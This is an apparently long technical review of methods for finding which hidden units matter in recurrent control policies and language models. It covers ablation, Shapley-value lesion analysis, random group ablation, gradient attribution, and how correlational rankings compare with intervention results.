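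Lan and colleagues measured how well each unit's cell state explained the variation in each action's score, which the policy uses to pick its action. They labelled the 10 units that best explained the direction scores "vector" units and the 10 that best explained the object scores "transition" units. As a control, they used the 10 units that explained the least of either set of scores, which they called "unspecialised". They then zeroed the cell and hidden states of one group at a time in each of 20 trained agents, and tested every damaged agent on 4,000 trials.

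Ablating the vector units added more steps than ablating the transition units when only directions were available, but fewer when only objects were available. Both differences were very consistent across the 20 agents (p < 0.0001). This double dissociation is strong evidence because general damage can't easily explain it. If the vector units were just more active or better connected, ablating them should have done more harm in both conditions.

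When the agents could use either method, losing vector units made them choose directions less often, and losing transition units made them choose objects less often. That shift alone would be weak evidence that the units compute where to go, since zeroing units that raise all four direction scores would make directions less attractive without removing any knowledge of the route. The agents' worse performance on trials with only directions is stronger evidence. They always took the action with the highest score, so lowering all four scores equally would not have changed their choice. They must have lost information about which direction was best.

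Several differences may explain why these classes predicted a deficit and the time cells did not. Lan and colleagues selected units by their relation to the policy's outputs. Lin and colleagues selected them by their tuning to elapsed time, but one of the tasks did not require information about elapsed time. Lan and colleagues also compared small groups of units from opposite ends of a ranking, using behaviours that should depend on different groups.

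The unspecialised units are a less useful control. They explain almost nothing about the actions, so they may be nearly inactive, and removing them could be harmless for reasons unrelated to navigation. Ablating random groups of ten would have shown how much damage losing ten typical units causes. The double dissociation does not depend on the unspecialised units, because each specialised group is the comparison for the other.

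### When the network fails because its state is unfamiliar

An ablated policy may fail because it needed the unit, or because the ablation produced a hidden state the policy never learned to handle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that such states can arise even when each replaced unit is given a value it takes in normal activity. Suppose the normal states of two units fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first unit's value from the state (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies about 1.41 from the centre, so the combination never occurs normally even though each value does. With enough replacements, the same happens for any shape of normal activity except a box aligned with the units' axes.

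An ablation that pushes activations outside their normal range is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network. The change is a problem if it activates pathways that normal inputs don't, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious. In a recurrent policy, an abnormal hidden state also feeds into the next one, and a robot that stumbles may then send the policy observations it has never received. Most hidden units will behave abnormally after a fall, whichever one the researcher ablated, so the steps before the fall are more informative.

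Checking an intervention by measuring how far the altered state lies from recorded states can fail badly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention produced unusual activity, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had worked through them. They scored each check by the probability that it would rank a success that relied on an artificial pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46, because the misleading interventions tended to look more natural than the genuine ones.

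A better check reran the intervention while keeping every later unit within the range it had in normal runs with the same output. If much of the effect disappeared, the effect had depended on abnormal activity. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. When each unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

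A researcher could adapt this check to a policy by repeating an ablation while limiting the remaining units to their normal ranges for that stage of the task. If a robot that fell over after the original ablation now walks, abnormal activity in the remaining units probably caused much of the failure. If it still falls, the result is harder to interpret, because the combination of values may be abnormal even though each value is within its normal range. The researcher should apply the same limits to the intact policy to check that they don't impair it.

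It is uncertain how often the problem arises in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one grammar task when the search for an effective intervention had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Liu and Chen looked for interventions that succeeded for the wrong reason. The main worry with ablation is failure for the wrong reason, which may be more common.

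### Moving the input until a unit falls silent

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) changes the network's input instead of its hidden units, which avoids states that no input could produce. Suppose a sensor reading x sets unit A to x and unit B to 2x. When x is 3, zeroing A directly gives (A, B) = (0, 6), which no reading could produce. Lowering x to 0 also silences A, but it silences B too, giving (0, 0), a state the network can reach.

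With many inputs and units, the method calculates how each chosen unit responds to each input. It then moves the inputs in small steps so that the chosen units decline at equal rates, using the smallest change of input that achieves this:

v = J⁺u

J contains the derivatives of the active chosen units with respect to the inputs, J⁺ is its pseudoinverse, u is a change that lowers each of those units equally, and v is the resulting direction in which the inputs move. The process stops when all the chosen units reach zero. The network computes every activation from an actual input, so its internal state is always one that an input can produce.

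Unlike ordinary ablation, the method shows what the network does in a nearby situation where unit A is off. Other units, such as B, may change too, so the result doesn't isolate A's effect. The path can also get stuck at a boundary where some units switch on or off, even if a suitable input exists elsewhere. Bleher used the method to find units that decline together in networks that sorted points into four quadrants and had at most 12 hidden and output units.

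The networks had no recurrence. In a recurrent policy, the hidden state depends on the whole history of observations, so a researcher would have to alter a sequence of observations and make sure the environment could have produced it. The method might still be useful for checking an ablation. If zeroing a unit makes a robot fall, but the robot walks normally after a slightly different history that leaves the unit at zero, the zero value alone probably did not cause the fall.

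### Testing the whole recurrent state first

Before testing units one by one, a researcher should check whether the policy needs its recurrent state at all. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, checked this for the controller of a simulated Unitree G1, a two-legged robot. The controller has 3,609 recurrent units with labels taken from a map of the fly nervous system.

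The intact controller succeeded in 19 of 21 combinations of terrain and speed. When Guan and colleagues reset all 3,609 units to zero before every decision, it failed in all 21, and every run ended after 1.14 to 1.30 seconds. The controller makes 50 decisions per second, so the robot stayed up for about 60 decisions.

They also paused the intact controller at 252 recorded moments and changed one part of its input or state for a single decision. Zeroing the recurrent units changed the action substantially. Altering the depth camera's image, or zeroing the separate memory that processes it, never changed the action. The depth branch's output had been zero in all 37,785 decisions of the intact runs, so there was no reason to test its units individually in these conditions.

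The reset is a coarse test, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. The controller updates its units by

h(t+1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α ReLU(h(t)W + input)

where α sets how quickly each unit changes and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Setting h(t) to zero removes the value that each unit carries forward and also the signals that the units send each other through W. Removing only one of these terms would show which the robot needs.

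Zero is also an unusual value for a robot in mid-stride. Every run starts with the units at zero, so the controller encounters that state only while the robot is in its starting pose. Replacing the whole state with one recorded at the same stage of another stride would keep the state plausible. If the robot could still walk, that would show that it needs a state that suits the stage of the stride, but not a detailed memory of its own recent steps.

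Other policies still work when their whole recurrent state is ablated. The fragile quadruped controller in the earlier study of fixed points, for example, kept walking with its recurrent state set to zero. A search for units that carry essential memories is unlikely to succeed in such a policy, but it could still find units whose removal does harm. For instance, if two units carry the same large signal and the readout subtracts one from the other, removing both may do less damage than removing only one.

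### Removing cells with known roles

Researchers rarely know in advance what a learned unit does, so they can't easily check the result of an ablation. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful exception, a rat model whose rhythm-generating circuit copies cell types from the mammalian spinal cord. V0v and V0d cells make limbs alternate, as in a walk or trot, while V3 cells make the left and right limbs move together, as in a bound. Training adjusted the layers that process sensation and drive the muscles, but not this circuit.

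In mice, removing both types of V0 cells leaves bounding as the only coordinated gait. Bhattasali and colleagues scaled the activity of the same cells to zero in their model while the simulated rat moved at 0.4 metres per second, and its trot turned into a bound. Scaling two groups of V3 cells to zero left the trot intact. Removing the V0 cells therefore changed the gait as expected, even though the body, the senses and the learned layers could have compensated.

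The trot survived until V0 activity fell to about 35% of normal, and the bound had replaced it by the time activity reached about 10%. A researcher who only halved the activity would have concluded that the cells didn't matter. The strengths of the circuit's connections are uncertain, so Bhattasali and colleagues also multiplied them by random factors. The trot remained the most common gait even when the factors had a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance of the circuit would produce a bound.

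Zero is a reasonable replacement value here because cell activity in the model ranges from 0 to 1, so a cell set to zero is silent. The V0 cells also fall silent when the intact rat bounds at high speed. Zeroing them at a moderate speed may therefore put the circuit into its normal high-speed pattern, which would be spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. The experiment still shows that V0 activity selects the gait, but it is an unusually favourable case, because zeroing an arbitrary unit in a trained LSTM is unlikely to produce another normal behaviour.

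The V3 result applies only to the speed tested. V3 activity rises with speed and promotes bounding, so removing V3 should matter most when the rat would normally bound. A unit that seems unimportant in one behaviour needs testing in the behaviour where it is most active.

### Controls

Ablating any group of units is likely to do some damage, so the relevant comparison is with random groups of the same size. In the study of grammar in language models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.88% when the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical contrast were fixed at their mean values. Fixing random units in the same way reduced it by 5.82%. Without this comparison, the whole 7.88% drop might have seemed specific to grammar.

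Lin and colleagues drew 50 random groups, which is enough for a simple test. If the chosen group is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of doing more damage than all 50. The random groups should come from outside the class under test. Ideally they should also match it in average activity, variability and the strength of outgoing connections, because zeroing very active units will usually do more damage, whatever those units compute.

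Testing several ablation strengths guards against conclusions that depend on one arbitrary choice. A researcher can scale the units by a series of factors, as in the rat model, or remove progressively more of them. A smooth decline suggests that behaviour depends on the amount of signal, while a sudden change suggests a threshold. Damage that appears only at strengths far outside the unit's normal range is weak evidence of what the unit does in ordinary rollouts.

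Testing unrelated behaviours shows whether the damage from a lesion is specific. Lin and colleagues trained other agents on a version of the memory task in which the left side was always correct, so there was nothing to remember. Lesions harmed these agents much less, but their task was also easier, and general damage usually affects hard tasks first. Testing one trained agent on two similarly difficult behaviours that are expected to depend on different groups of units avoids this problem.

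## How are units found that matter only in groups?

Ablating one unit at a time can miss redundant units, because the remaining units compensate for the one removed. Ablating groups of units addresses this, but a policy with 128 units has 8,128 possible pairs and about 95 billion possible groups of seven. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which groups to test and a rule for dividing the damage among a group's members.

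### Two copies of a cue

Suppose units A and B each store a cue of +1 or −1, and the policy's action is sign(A + B), with a random choice if the sum is zero. The correct action matches the cue. After a cue of +1, the sum is 2. Zeroing A lowers it to 1, which has the same sign, so the policy still chooses correctly. Zeroing B has the same effect. Zeroing both makes the sum 0, and the policy is right only half the time.

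Removing either of the two units alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing both reduces it by 50 percentage points, so adding up the single effects underestimates the pair's contribution. The sum overestimates the contribution when a policy needs both units at once. If removing either one reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, the single effects add up to 100 points, twice what the pair contributes.

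Whether B can compensate for A also depends on the value that replaces A. B is enough when A is zeroed, but if the researcher reverses A's sign instead, the two units cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. If they replace A with its value from a random rollout, the replacement is wrong half the time and accuracy falls to 75%. With a third copy of the cue, even reversing A would not lower accuracy, because the other two units would outweigh it.

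### The Shapley value

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a team's winnings among players who depend on one another. Applied to a policy, it is a unit's average added contribution over all the orders in which a researcher could put the units back:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all n! orders

Here n is the number of units, S is the set of units restored before unit i in a given order, and v is the policy's performance with only those units working. For the two units that carry copies of the cue, v is 0.5 with neither working and 1 with either or both working.

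| Order of restoring | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The values sum to 0.5, the policy's gain over chance. The sum always equals the difference in performance between the intact policy and one with every unit removed, because the steps in each order add up to that difference.

In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Ghorbani and Zou derive three other properties. A unit that adds nothing to any group has a value of zero. Two units that add the same amount to every group have equal values. If the performance measure is the sum of two parts, each unit's value is the sum of its values for those parts. A researcher can therefore split a walking robot's score into speed and stability and see which a unit supports.

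A unit's Shapley value doesn't reveal whether the unit is redundant. When a policy needs both A and B, whichever unit the researcher restores last adds the whole 0.5, so each unit again gets 0.25. To tell the cases apart, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used a measure of pairwise interaction:

interaction = value of the pair as one unit − value of A with B removed − value of B with A removed

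For the two copies of the cue, this is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, and a negative result indicates overlap. For two units that the policy needs together, it is 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 0.5, which indicates synergy.

### Estimating the values

An exact calculation requires measuring performance for every possible group of units. Ten units form 1,024 groups, and 128 units form about 3 × 10³⁸. Researchers instead remove the units one by one in many random orders and average the drop in performance when each unit is removed. This estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. For unit A, the drop is 0.5 in half the orders and 0 in the other half, so the standard error is 0.025 after 100 orders and about 0.008 after 1,000.

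Each order still requires one measurement per unit, and each measurement may require many rollouts. For a 128-unit policy, 1,000 orders involve up to 128,000 group ablations, or 12.8 million rollouts if each group needs 100. Even so, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applied this kind of analysis to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters, and found expert subnetworks that specialise in particular languages. One way to reduce the computation is to find a few candidate units with a faster method and calculate Shapley values only for those, leaving the rest of the policy intact.

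### Lesions in evolved agents

Researchers began lesioning groups of units in small recurrent controllers produced by simulated evolution more than two decades ago. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin first tried their method on a ten-neuron recurrent network that they had wired by hand to be difficult for simpler analyses. They defined performance as the activity of neuron 10. Neuron 9's activity correlated with performance but had no significant effect on it. Lesioning neurons 4, 5 and 6 one at a time did not reveal their importance, because they were involved in redundant interactions.

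The method fits a model that predicts performance after any combination of lesions:

predicted performance = f(c₁m₁ + … + cₙmₙ)

The variable mᵢ is 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, cᵢ is the neuron's contribution, and f is a curve that never decreases. The algorithm alternately adjusts f and the contributions until the prediction error stops falling. Trained on 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations, it identified every neuron that mattered. Its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated with the true results at 0.9978.

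Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then analysed three evolved agents that foraged for food. Each had a "command neuron" that switched the network between modes of behaviour, and the method gave this neuron a high contribution in all three. The motor neurons' contributions were near zero in one agent, which could sense its position, but substantial in the other two, whose memory relied on feedback from the motor neurons. To separate this feedback from the motor commands, the lesions cut only the motor neurons' signals to the rest of the network.

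*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) applied the same principle more extensively to evolved agents, including their individual connections. Its predictions of the damage from multiple lesions were significantly better than those based on single lesions.

This approach is limited because it describes each group of neurons by a single sum. Suppose a robot can brake through neurons A and B together, or through C and D together, but not through A and C or B and D. Then a + b and c + d would both have to be larger than a + c and b + d, which is impossible because each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d.

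The Shapley value has no such restriction, because it is calculated from the measured performance of each group and requires no assumption about how units combine. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced it to lesion research as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA). Early versions required the measured or approximate performance of every group. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), by the same researchers, introduced versions for larger networks.

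Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006), in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, started with Shapley values and worked out how an agent counts. Their agents had ten fully interconnected neurons and lived in a grid world. To eat, an agent had to stand still on a piece of food for a fixed number of steps and close its mouth on the last step. Its sensors gave the same readings throughout the wait, so it had to keep count internally.

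Researchers tested every combination of neuron lesions and a sample of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of connection lesions. To lesion a neuron, they made it fire at random at its usual average rate instead of silencing it. To separate counting from finding food, they disturbed connections only while the agent stood on food, and measured how many of its visits to food ended in a meal.

In an agent that counted to seven, only connections among four neurons contributed significantly. Recordings of those neurons showed that food excited neuron 4, which excited neuron 7. Neuron 7 accumulated this input over several steps and fired on the sixth, which suppressed neuron 4 and closed the mouth on the seventh. Neuron 7's ability to accumulate input changed its firing on only about 3% of the agent's steps. Yet when Saggie-Wexler and colleagues removed that ability from different groups of neurons, losing it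 in neuron 7 did the most damage on average.

### A lesion that repairs another

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single and multiple lesions in an evolved network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and scored 337 on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a typical human player. They lesioned every neuron and every connection separately. To estimate Shapley values, they also sampled 1,000 orderings, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions, each tested in 16 games.

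Among the single-neuron lesions, silencing either of two input neurons did the most damage. Silencing neuron 0, which removed all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect. But when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut individual connections instead, the most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself, which crippled the agent.

Neuron 0 produced the command to do nothing. Input neuron −4 excited neuron 0, which also inhibited itself through a self-connection. Cutting the self-connection let neuron 0 override the other commands, and the agent froze. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well restored the agent's play. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second lesion undoes the damage from the first. The following results simplify the example by counting playing as 1 and freezing as 0.

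| Connections left in place | Result | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Input and self-inhibition | Plays | 1 |
| Self-inhibition only | Plays | 1 |
| Input only | Freezes | 0 |
| Neither | Plays | 1 |

Restoring the self-inhibition first adds 0 and restoring it second adds 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Restoring the input first subtracts 1 and restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is −0.5. In the real network, too, the self-inhibition had the highest value of any connection and the input had a large negative one. Cutting only the input would not have revealed its harmful influence, because the self-inhibition was already cancelling it.

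Neuron 0 also had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, which Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute to its self-inhibition. That explanation seems incomplete, because a silent neuron 0 can't freeze the agent, so silencing it also removes the need for self-inhibition. Since removing neuron 0 from the intact network did almost nothing, its high value must come from networks in which other neurons were already lesioned. With 19 neurons, just over half the weight in each neuron's Shapley value goes to cases in which at least nine of the other 18 are missing.

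A unit's high Shapley value therefore doesn't predict what will happen if a researcher removes it from a working policy. Ablating that unit alone tests this directly. The Shapley value is more useful for finding units whose influence depends on other units. The researcher then still has to work out the mechanism, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did for neuron 0.

They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons' activity. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. The agreement between the two single-lesion measurements therefore doesn't confirm the single-lesion ranking, because both can miss the same interaction between neurons.

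### Gradients in a robot that recovers from a push

The evolved networks were small enough for researchers to lesion a broad sample of unit groups. Rush and colleagues (2024) looked for important groups in a more realistic controller, a 128-cell LSTM that made a simulated ANYmal robot walk. The LSTM received 176 observations, including joint positions and ground height, and set 12 motor torques 50 times a second.

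The controller had trained on rough terrain with random pushes of at most 0.24 times the robot's body weight along each axis. Rush and colleagues tested it with a sideways push of 3.5 times body weight that lasted 80 milliseconds. The robot recovered in nearly every trial when the push came just as the left front and right hind feet landed, but in only 54.1% of trials when averaged over all stages of the stride. They ran the ablations with the push timed to that landing, when the controller had the most performance to lose.

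The robot recovered from the push by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side and taking a wide step. In each ablation trial, Rush and colleagues held the chosen units at their cycle averages from the start of the trial until the end of the recovery period. With all the recurrent units held this way, the robot could still walk when it was not pushed, although its speed fell from 2.0 to 1.6 metres per second. The search was therefore for units that help the robot recover rather than units it needs to walk.

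They first looked for units that drove the right hind hip, using gradient-times-input:

contribution of unit i = hᵢ × ∂a/∂hᵢ

Here a is the hip torque, and the derivative measures how much the torque would change if the unit's value rose slightly. One backward calculation through the network gives the derivative for every unit, so this takes much less computation than ablating them all.

With a linear readout, the derivative is the unit's weight wᵢ, and zeroing the unit at that step would reduce the torque by exactly its contribution, wᵢhᵢ. Rush and colleagues compared each unit's contribution after the push with its contribution in a normal stride. If the readout is linear, the difference is wᵢ times the change in the unit's activity, which is close to the immediate effect of fixing the unit at its normal level.

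Among the hidden units that feed the readout, units 13, 56, 101 and 108 showed the largest differences. Fixing all four reduced the recovery rate from 100% to 42%. As Rush and colleagues fixed more of the units that feed the readout, choosing them by gradient-times-input lowered recovery significantly more than choosing them at random.

The same calculation was much less useful for the values that the LSTM carried over from the previous step. For cell states, choosing units by their gradients had only a weak advantage over choosing them at random. For the carried-over hidden states, random choices did more damage than gradient-based ones.

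One likely reason is that carried-over values pass through the LSTM's gates and squashing functions before they affect the torque, while the derivative describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose an output is tanh(A + B), where A and B are both 2. The output is about 0.999, but the curve is so flat there that each unit's gradient-times-input is only about 0.003. Zeroing A lowers the output to 0.96, and zeroing both lowers it to 0. So a gradient can make redundant units look negligible for the same reason that a single ablation can.

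### Random group ablation

Rush and colleagues tested the carried-over values in random groups. They ran 400 trials in parallel, fixed a different random set of eight units in each, and pushed every robot. They then repeated the trials, adding eight more units to each set every time, until they had fixed all 128.

From these trials they calculated each unit's conditional recovery rate, which is the share of robots that recovered among the trials in which that unit was one of those ablated:

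rᵢ(k) = recoveries with unit i among the k ablated units / trials with unit i among the k ablated units

If every unit contributed equally, these rates would differ only by chance. Seven cell-state units, numbers 6, 13, 18, 54, 60, 73 and 94, had noticeably lower rates than the others. When Rush and colleagues fixed just those seven, recovery fell from 100% to 3%. When they chose units at random or by gradients, they had to fix almost all 128 cell states before recovery fell nearly that low. Finding the seven took 6,400 trials (16 rounds of 400), far fewer than the 95 billion possible groups of that size.

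For example, suppose two of 128 units, A and B, each hold a copy of the same cue and the other 126 do nothing. Accuracy after a random ablation then depends only on whether the ablated set includes both A and B.

| Units ablated | Accuracy when A is among them | Accuracy when a given irrelevant unit is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 75.2% | 87.8% |

With eight units ablated, the set rarely includes both copies, and each unit is ablated in only about 25 of the 400 trials. A gap of less than 3 points would be undetectable. With 64 ablated, the gap is more than 12 points, and each unit is ablated in about 200 trials, so the standard error is roughly 3 points. Large groups are therefore much better for detecting redundancy, as long as the policy still performs well enough for a further drop to be measurable.

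With 128 units to compare, some will have low rates by chance, and an unimportant unit may have a low rate because it often happened to share a group with important ones. Each of the 400 sets also kept its earlier members as it grew, so a chance pairing early on persisted through all the later rounds. The separate ablation of the seven units is therefore much stronger evidence than their conditional rates.

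Random group ablation is closely related to the Shapley value. For each group size, a researcher can subtract the average performance with unit i ablated from the average performance with unit i intact. The sum of these differences over every size from 1 to n − 1, divided by n, equals the unit's Shapley value minus the average Shapley value of all n units. Rush and colleagues tested only group sizes that were multiples of eight, but their data could still give a rough Shapley ranking of the cell states without further trials.

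### Why the two searches found different units

Only two of the seven cell-state units had stood out when Rush and colleagues ranked units by gradient-times-input. They concluded that the other five mattered for recovery but did not drive the hip torque. That is plausible, because the random search measured whether the robot stayed up, which also depends on the other 11 torques and on what the robot does over the next few strides. For example, a unit that helps a front leg brace could be essential to recovery without influencing the right hind hip.

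The flat part of a squashing function, as in the tanh example, could also hide the effect of a unit that drives the hip. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could fix the five units during a push and measure the hip torque. If the torque stayed normal but the robot fell, the units would be acting through something other than hip torque. The measurement should cover only the first few steps after the push, before the robot's altered movement changes its observations.

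The drops to 42% and 3% can't be used to rank the two methods, because one group has four units and the other seven, and the ablations act at different points in the network. The groups may also overlap in function. Unit 13 is in both, in one for the value it sends to the readout and in the other for its cell state.

It also remains unclear how recovery depends on the seven units in combination. The robot might fall if any one of them is held fixed, or it might still recover with several held fixed. Seven units have only 128 subsets, so a researcher could test them all and calculate exact Shapley values and interactions. At 100 trials per subset, that would take 12,800 trials, twice as many as the original search.

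### Finding groups across many situations

Rush and colleagues searched for units that mattered in one kind of emergency. Shilov, Fel and colleagues developed a search that doesn't require choosing a behaviour in advance (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model without a recurrent hidden state, but most of the steps would transfer to recurrent policies.

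For each of ten million prompts, Shilov and colleagues used the absolute value of gradient-times-input to find the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the model's prediction. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used an algorithm to divide the resulting graph into tightly linked groups, which they tested by ablation on new prompts.

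One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, made the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the damage from zeroing neurons by the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, whereas zeroing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. They also zeroed about 86,000 other neurons of the same type in those layers, keeping only the six and four "always on" neurons (ones that ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts). This gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

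Shilov and colleagues also removed progressively larger subsets of the six neurons. Removing any one had almost no effect on the prediction, but removing several together could change it substantially. They describe this as redundant voting. A search that removed one neuron at a time would probably have discarded all six. The gradient search could still find them because it kept the top five neurons in each layer, however small their individual effects.

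A researcher could adapt this method to a recurrent policy by replacing the prompts with moments from many rollouts and linking units that influence the action at the same moments. The gradients would have to span several time steps to include units that act through memory. The method would miss behaviour that depends on large numbers of units. In Llama, the groups accounted for the contribution of even one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts.

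Some policies have small influential groups of units. Hawes and Nolan could predictably shift where their track-running agent stopped by manipulating fewer than 2% of its units, provided they chose the units by their measured effect on behaviour.

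## Do correlational rankings pick the units that interventions pick?

In one simple kind of policy, a correlational ranking and an ablation ranking must agree. Suppose the action is a weighted sum of hidden units, a = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ, and the units vary independently of one another. The correlation between unit i and the action is then

rᵢ = wᵢσᵢ / σₐ

where σᵢ and σₐ are the standard deviations of the unit and the action. Fixing the unit at its mean changes the action by wᵢ times the unit's deviation from that mean. The average squared change is wᵢ²σᵢ², which is a fraction rᵢ² of the action's variance. Ordering the units by squared correlation therefore gives the same list as ordering them by the effect of this ablation.

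The units of a trained recurrent policy carry overlapping signals, drive one another, and often affect the action through several nonlinear layers. Correlation may still find the causally important units, but researchers can only confirm this by comparing its ranking with the results of interventions. Hawes and Nolan made this comparison in their track-running networks, and correlation did rather badly. It has done much better in some other recurrent networks, and the differences between the experiments suggest when to trust it.

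### The track task and the networks

Hawes and Nolan based their task on an experiment with mice. The track is 200 units long, with a "black box" at each end and a reward zone between locations 95 and 105. At each step, the agent chooses to stop or go, and going moves it forward at a random speed. It has to stop in the reward zone and then run to the end of the track to start the next trial. It observes its speed, whether it is in a black box and whether it has just received a reward. On half the trials, a cue also switches on inside the reward zone.

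Without the cue, the agent can work out its location by adding up its speed over time, which is called path integration. At a familiar average speed, it could also succeed by counting steps. To rule out step counting, Hawes and Nolan tested trained agents at half and twice the usual speeds. The agents still found the reward zone, whereas an agent that counted steps would have stopped far too early at half speed and far too late at twice the speed.

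Hawes and Nolan trained 162 networks, using three random seeds for each of 54 designs. The designs had 64, 256 or 512 recurrent units and differed in their nonlinear functions and in the number of layers before and after the recurrent one. They kept only the networks that earned more than 95% of the available reward, which was about half of them. Most of their detailed results come from one network with 512 recurrent units and four further layers between those units and the choice of action. Because of these layers, the weights leaving a unit don't directly give its effect on the action.

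### Clamping low-dimensional activity

Before comparing units, Hawes and Nolan tested whether the main directions of hidden activity affect behaviour. At every step, their low-dimensional activity clamp converts the hidden state into its principal components, replaces one or more of them with chosen values, and converts the result back. Clamping component k at the value c gives

h′ = h + (c − zₖ)vₖ

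where zₖ is the activity's normal position along the component and vₖ contains the units' loadings. The later layers and the next recurrent update both receive h′ instead of h. Clamping a component at zero holds it at its average.

| Clamp | Result |
|---|---|
| All but the first 4 components at zero | The network tracks location but earns less reward |
| All but the first 15 at zero | More than 99% of rewards at the usual speeds |
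| Component 1, 2 or 4 at zero | Both reward and location tracking suffer |
| Component 3 at zero | Damage appears only at unfamiliar speeds |
| Component 6 at zero | Performance without a cue falls by 93% |

Fifteen of the 512 components were enough for the agent to earn nearly all of the reward, although unfamiliar speeds required more than 35. Clamping the sixth component, which explains only 4.1% of the variance, barely affected how accurately a decoder could recover the agent's location. But the agent could hardly do without that component on trials with no cue, so someone looking for location signals would have missed a component that mattered.

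Hawes and Nolan checked whether such a small component had such a large effect because the intervention pushed the network into an abnormal state. They found that activity stayed on its usual path and individual units stayed within their usual ranges. When they instead multiplied every recurrent weight by 1.1, activity moved far from its usual path and reward fell to 12.8%. The check makes an abnormal state less likely, but it can't rule out unusual combinations of individually normal values.

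They also clamped the first two components at the values they normally take at particular places on the track. The agent never stopped when the values came from far outside the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when they came from the zone or just before it. This is much stronger evidence than accurate decoding, because the same imposed signal produced the same behaviour wherever the agent was.

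When Hawes and Nolan clamped the components at values from places far from the reward zone, the agent ran through the zone despite the cue. The cue triggered stops only when the clamped values came from places close to the zone. Clamping had similar effects across 92 successfully trained networks, so the effects don't depend on one particular design or seed.

### Ranking the units

A clamp changes every unit in proportion to its loading, so it doesn't show which units the behaviour depends on. To find out, Hawes and Nolan ranked the units in several ways. Two of the rankings used only recordings. One ranked units by the Pearson correlation between their output and the agent's location, and the other by their loading on a leading component, usually the second.

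The third ranking used the displacement score, which relies on an intervention. To compute the score, a researcher silences one unit's output to the other recurrent units during replay at a constant speed of 1 and measures how far the most likely stopping place moves.

A simplified network shows how units with equal correlations can have very different displacement scores. Suppose each unit's signal rises in proportion to the location x, the network adds these signals to estimate x, and the agent stops when the estimate reaches 100. All the units have a correlation of 1 with location. If unit i supplies a share b of the estimate, removing it leaves an estimate of (1 − b)x, and the agent stops at

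x = 100 / (1 − b)

A unit that supplies 0.1% of the estimate moves the stop to 100.1, while one that supplies 10% moves it to 111.

In the same example, a change in stopping location is easier to detect than a loss of reward. The reward zone extends to 105, so the agent collects every reward until the removed units account for nearly 5% of the estimate. If eight units each supply 1% of the estimate, removing any one moves the stop to 101, and the agent still collects every reward. Removing all eight moves the stop to about 109, and the agent misses the reward. Multiplying the eight outputs by 0.3 moves the stop to about 106, and multiplying them by 2.25 moves it to about 91.

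### What happened when the rankings disagreed

Hawes and Nolan designed two comparisons to separate displacement from what a unit encodes. They took the 16 units most correlated with location and zeroed either the eight with the highest displacement scores or the other eight. They did the same with the ten units with the largest loadings on the second component, zeroing either the five with the highest displacement scores or the other five. The units in each comparison have similar recordings, so a difference in damage must come from something the recordings don't capture.

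Units with similar activity profiles or similar loadings had markedly different effects on behaviour, so loadings alone were not enough to identify the influential units. Loadings did carry some information, since ablating units in order of loading also shifted the stopping location eventually, but this took larger groups.

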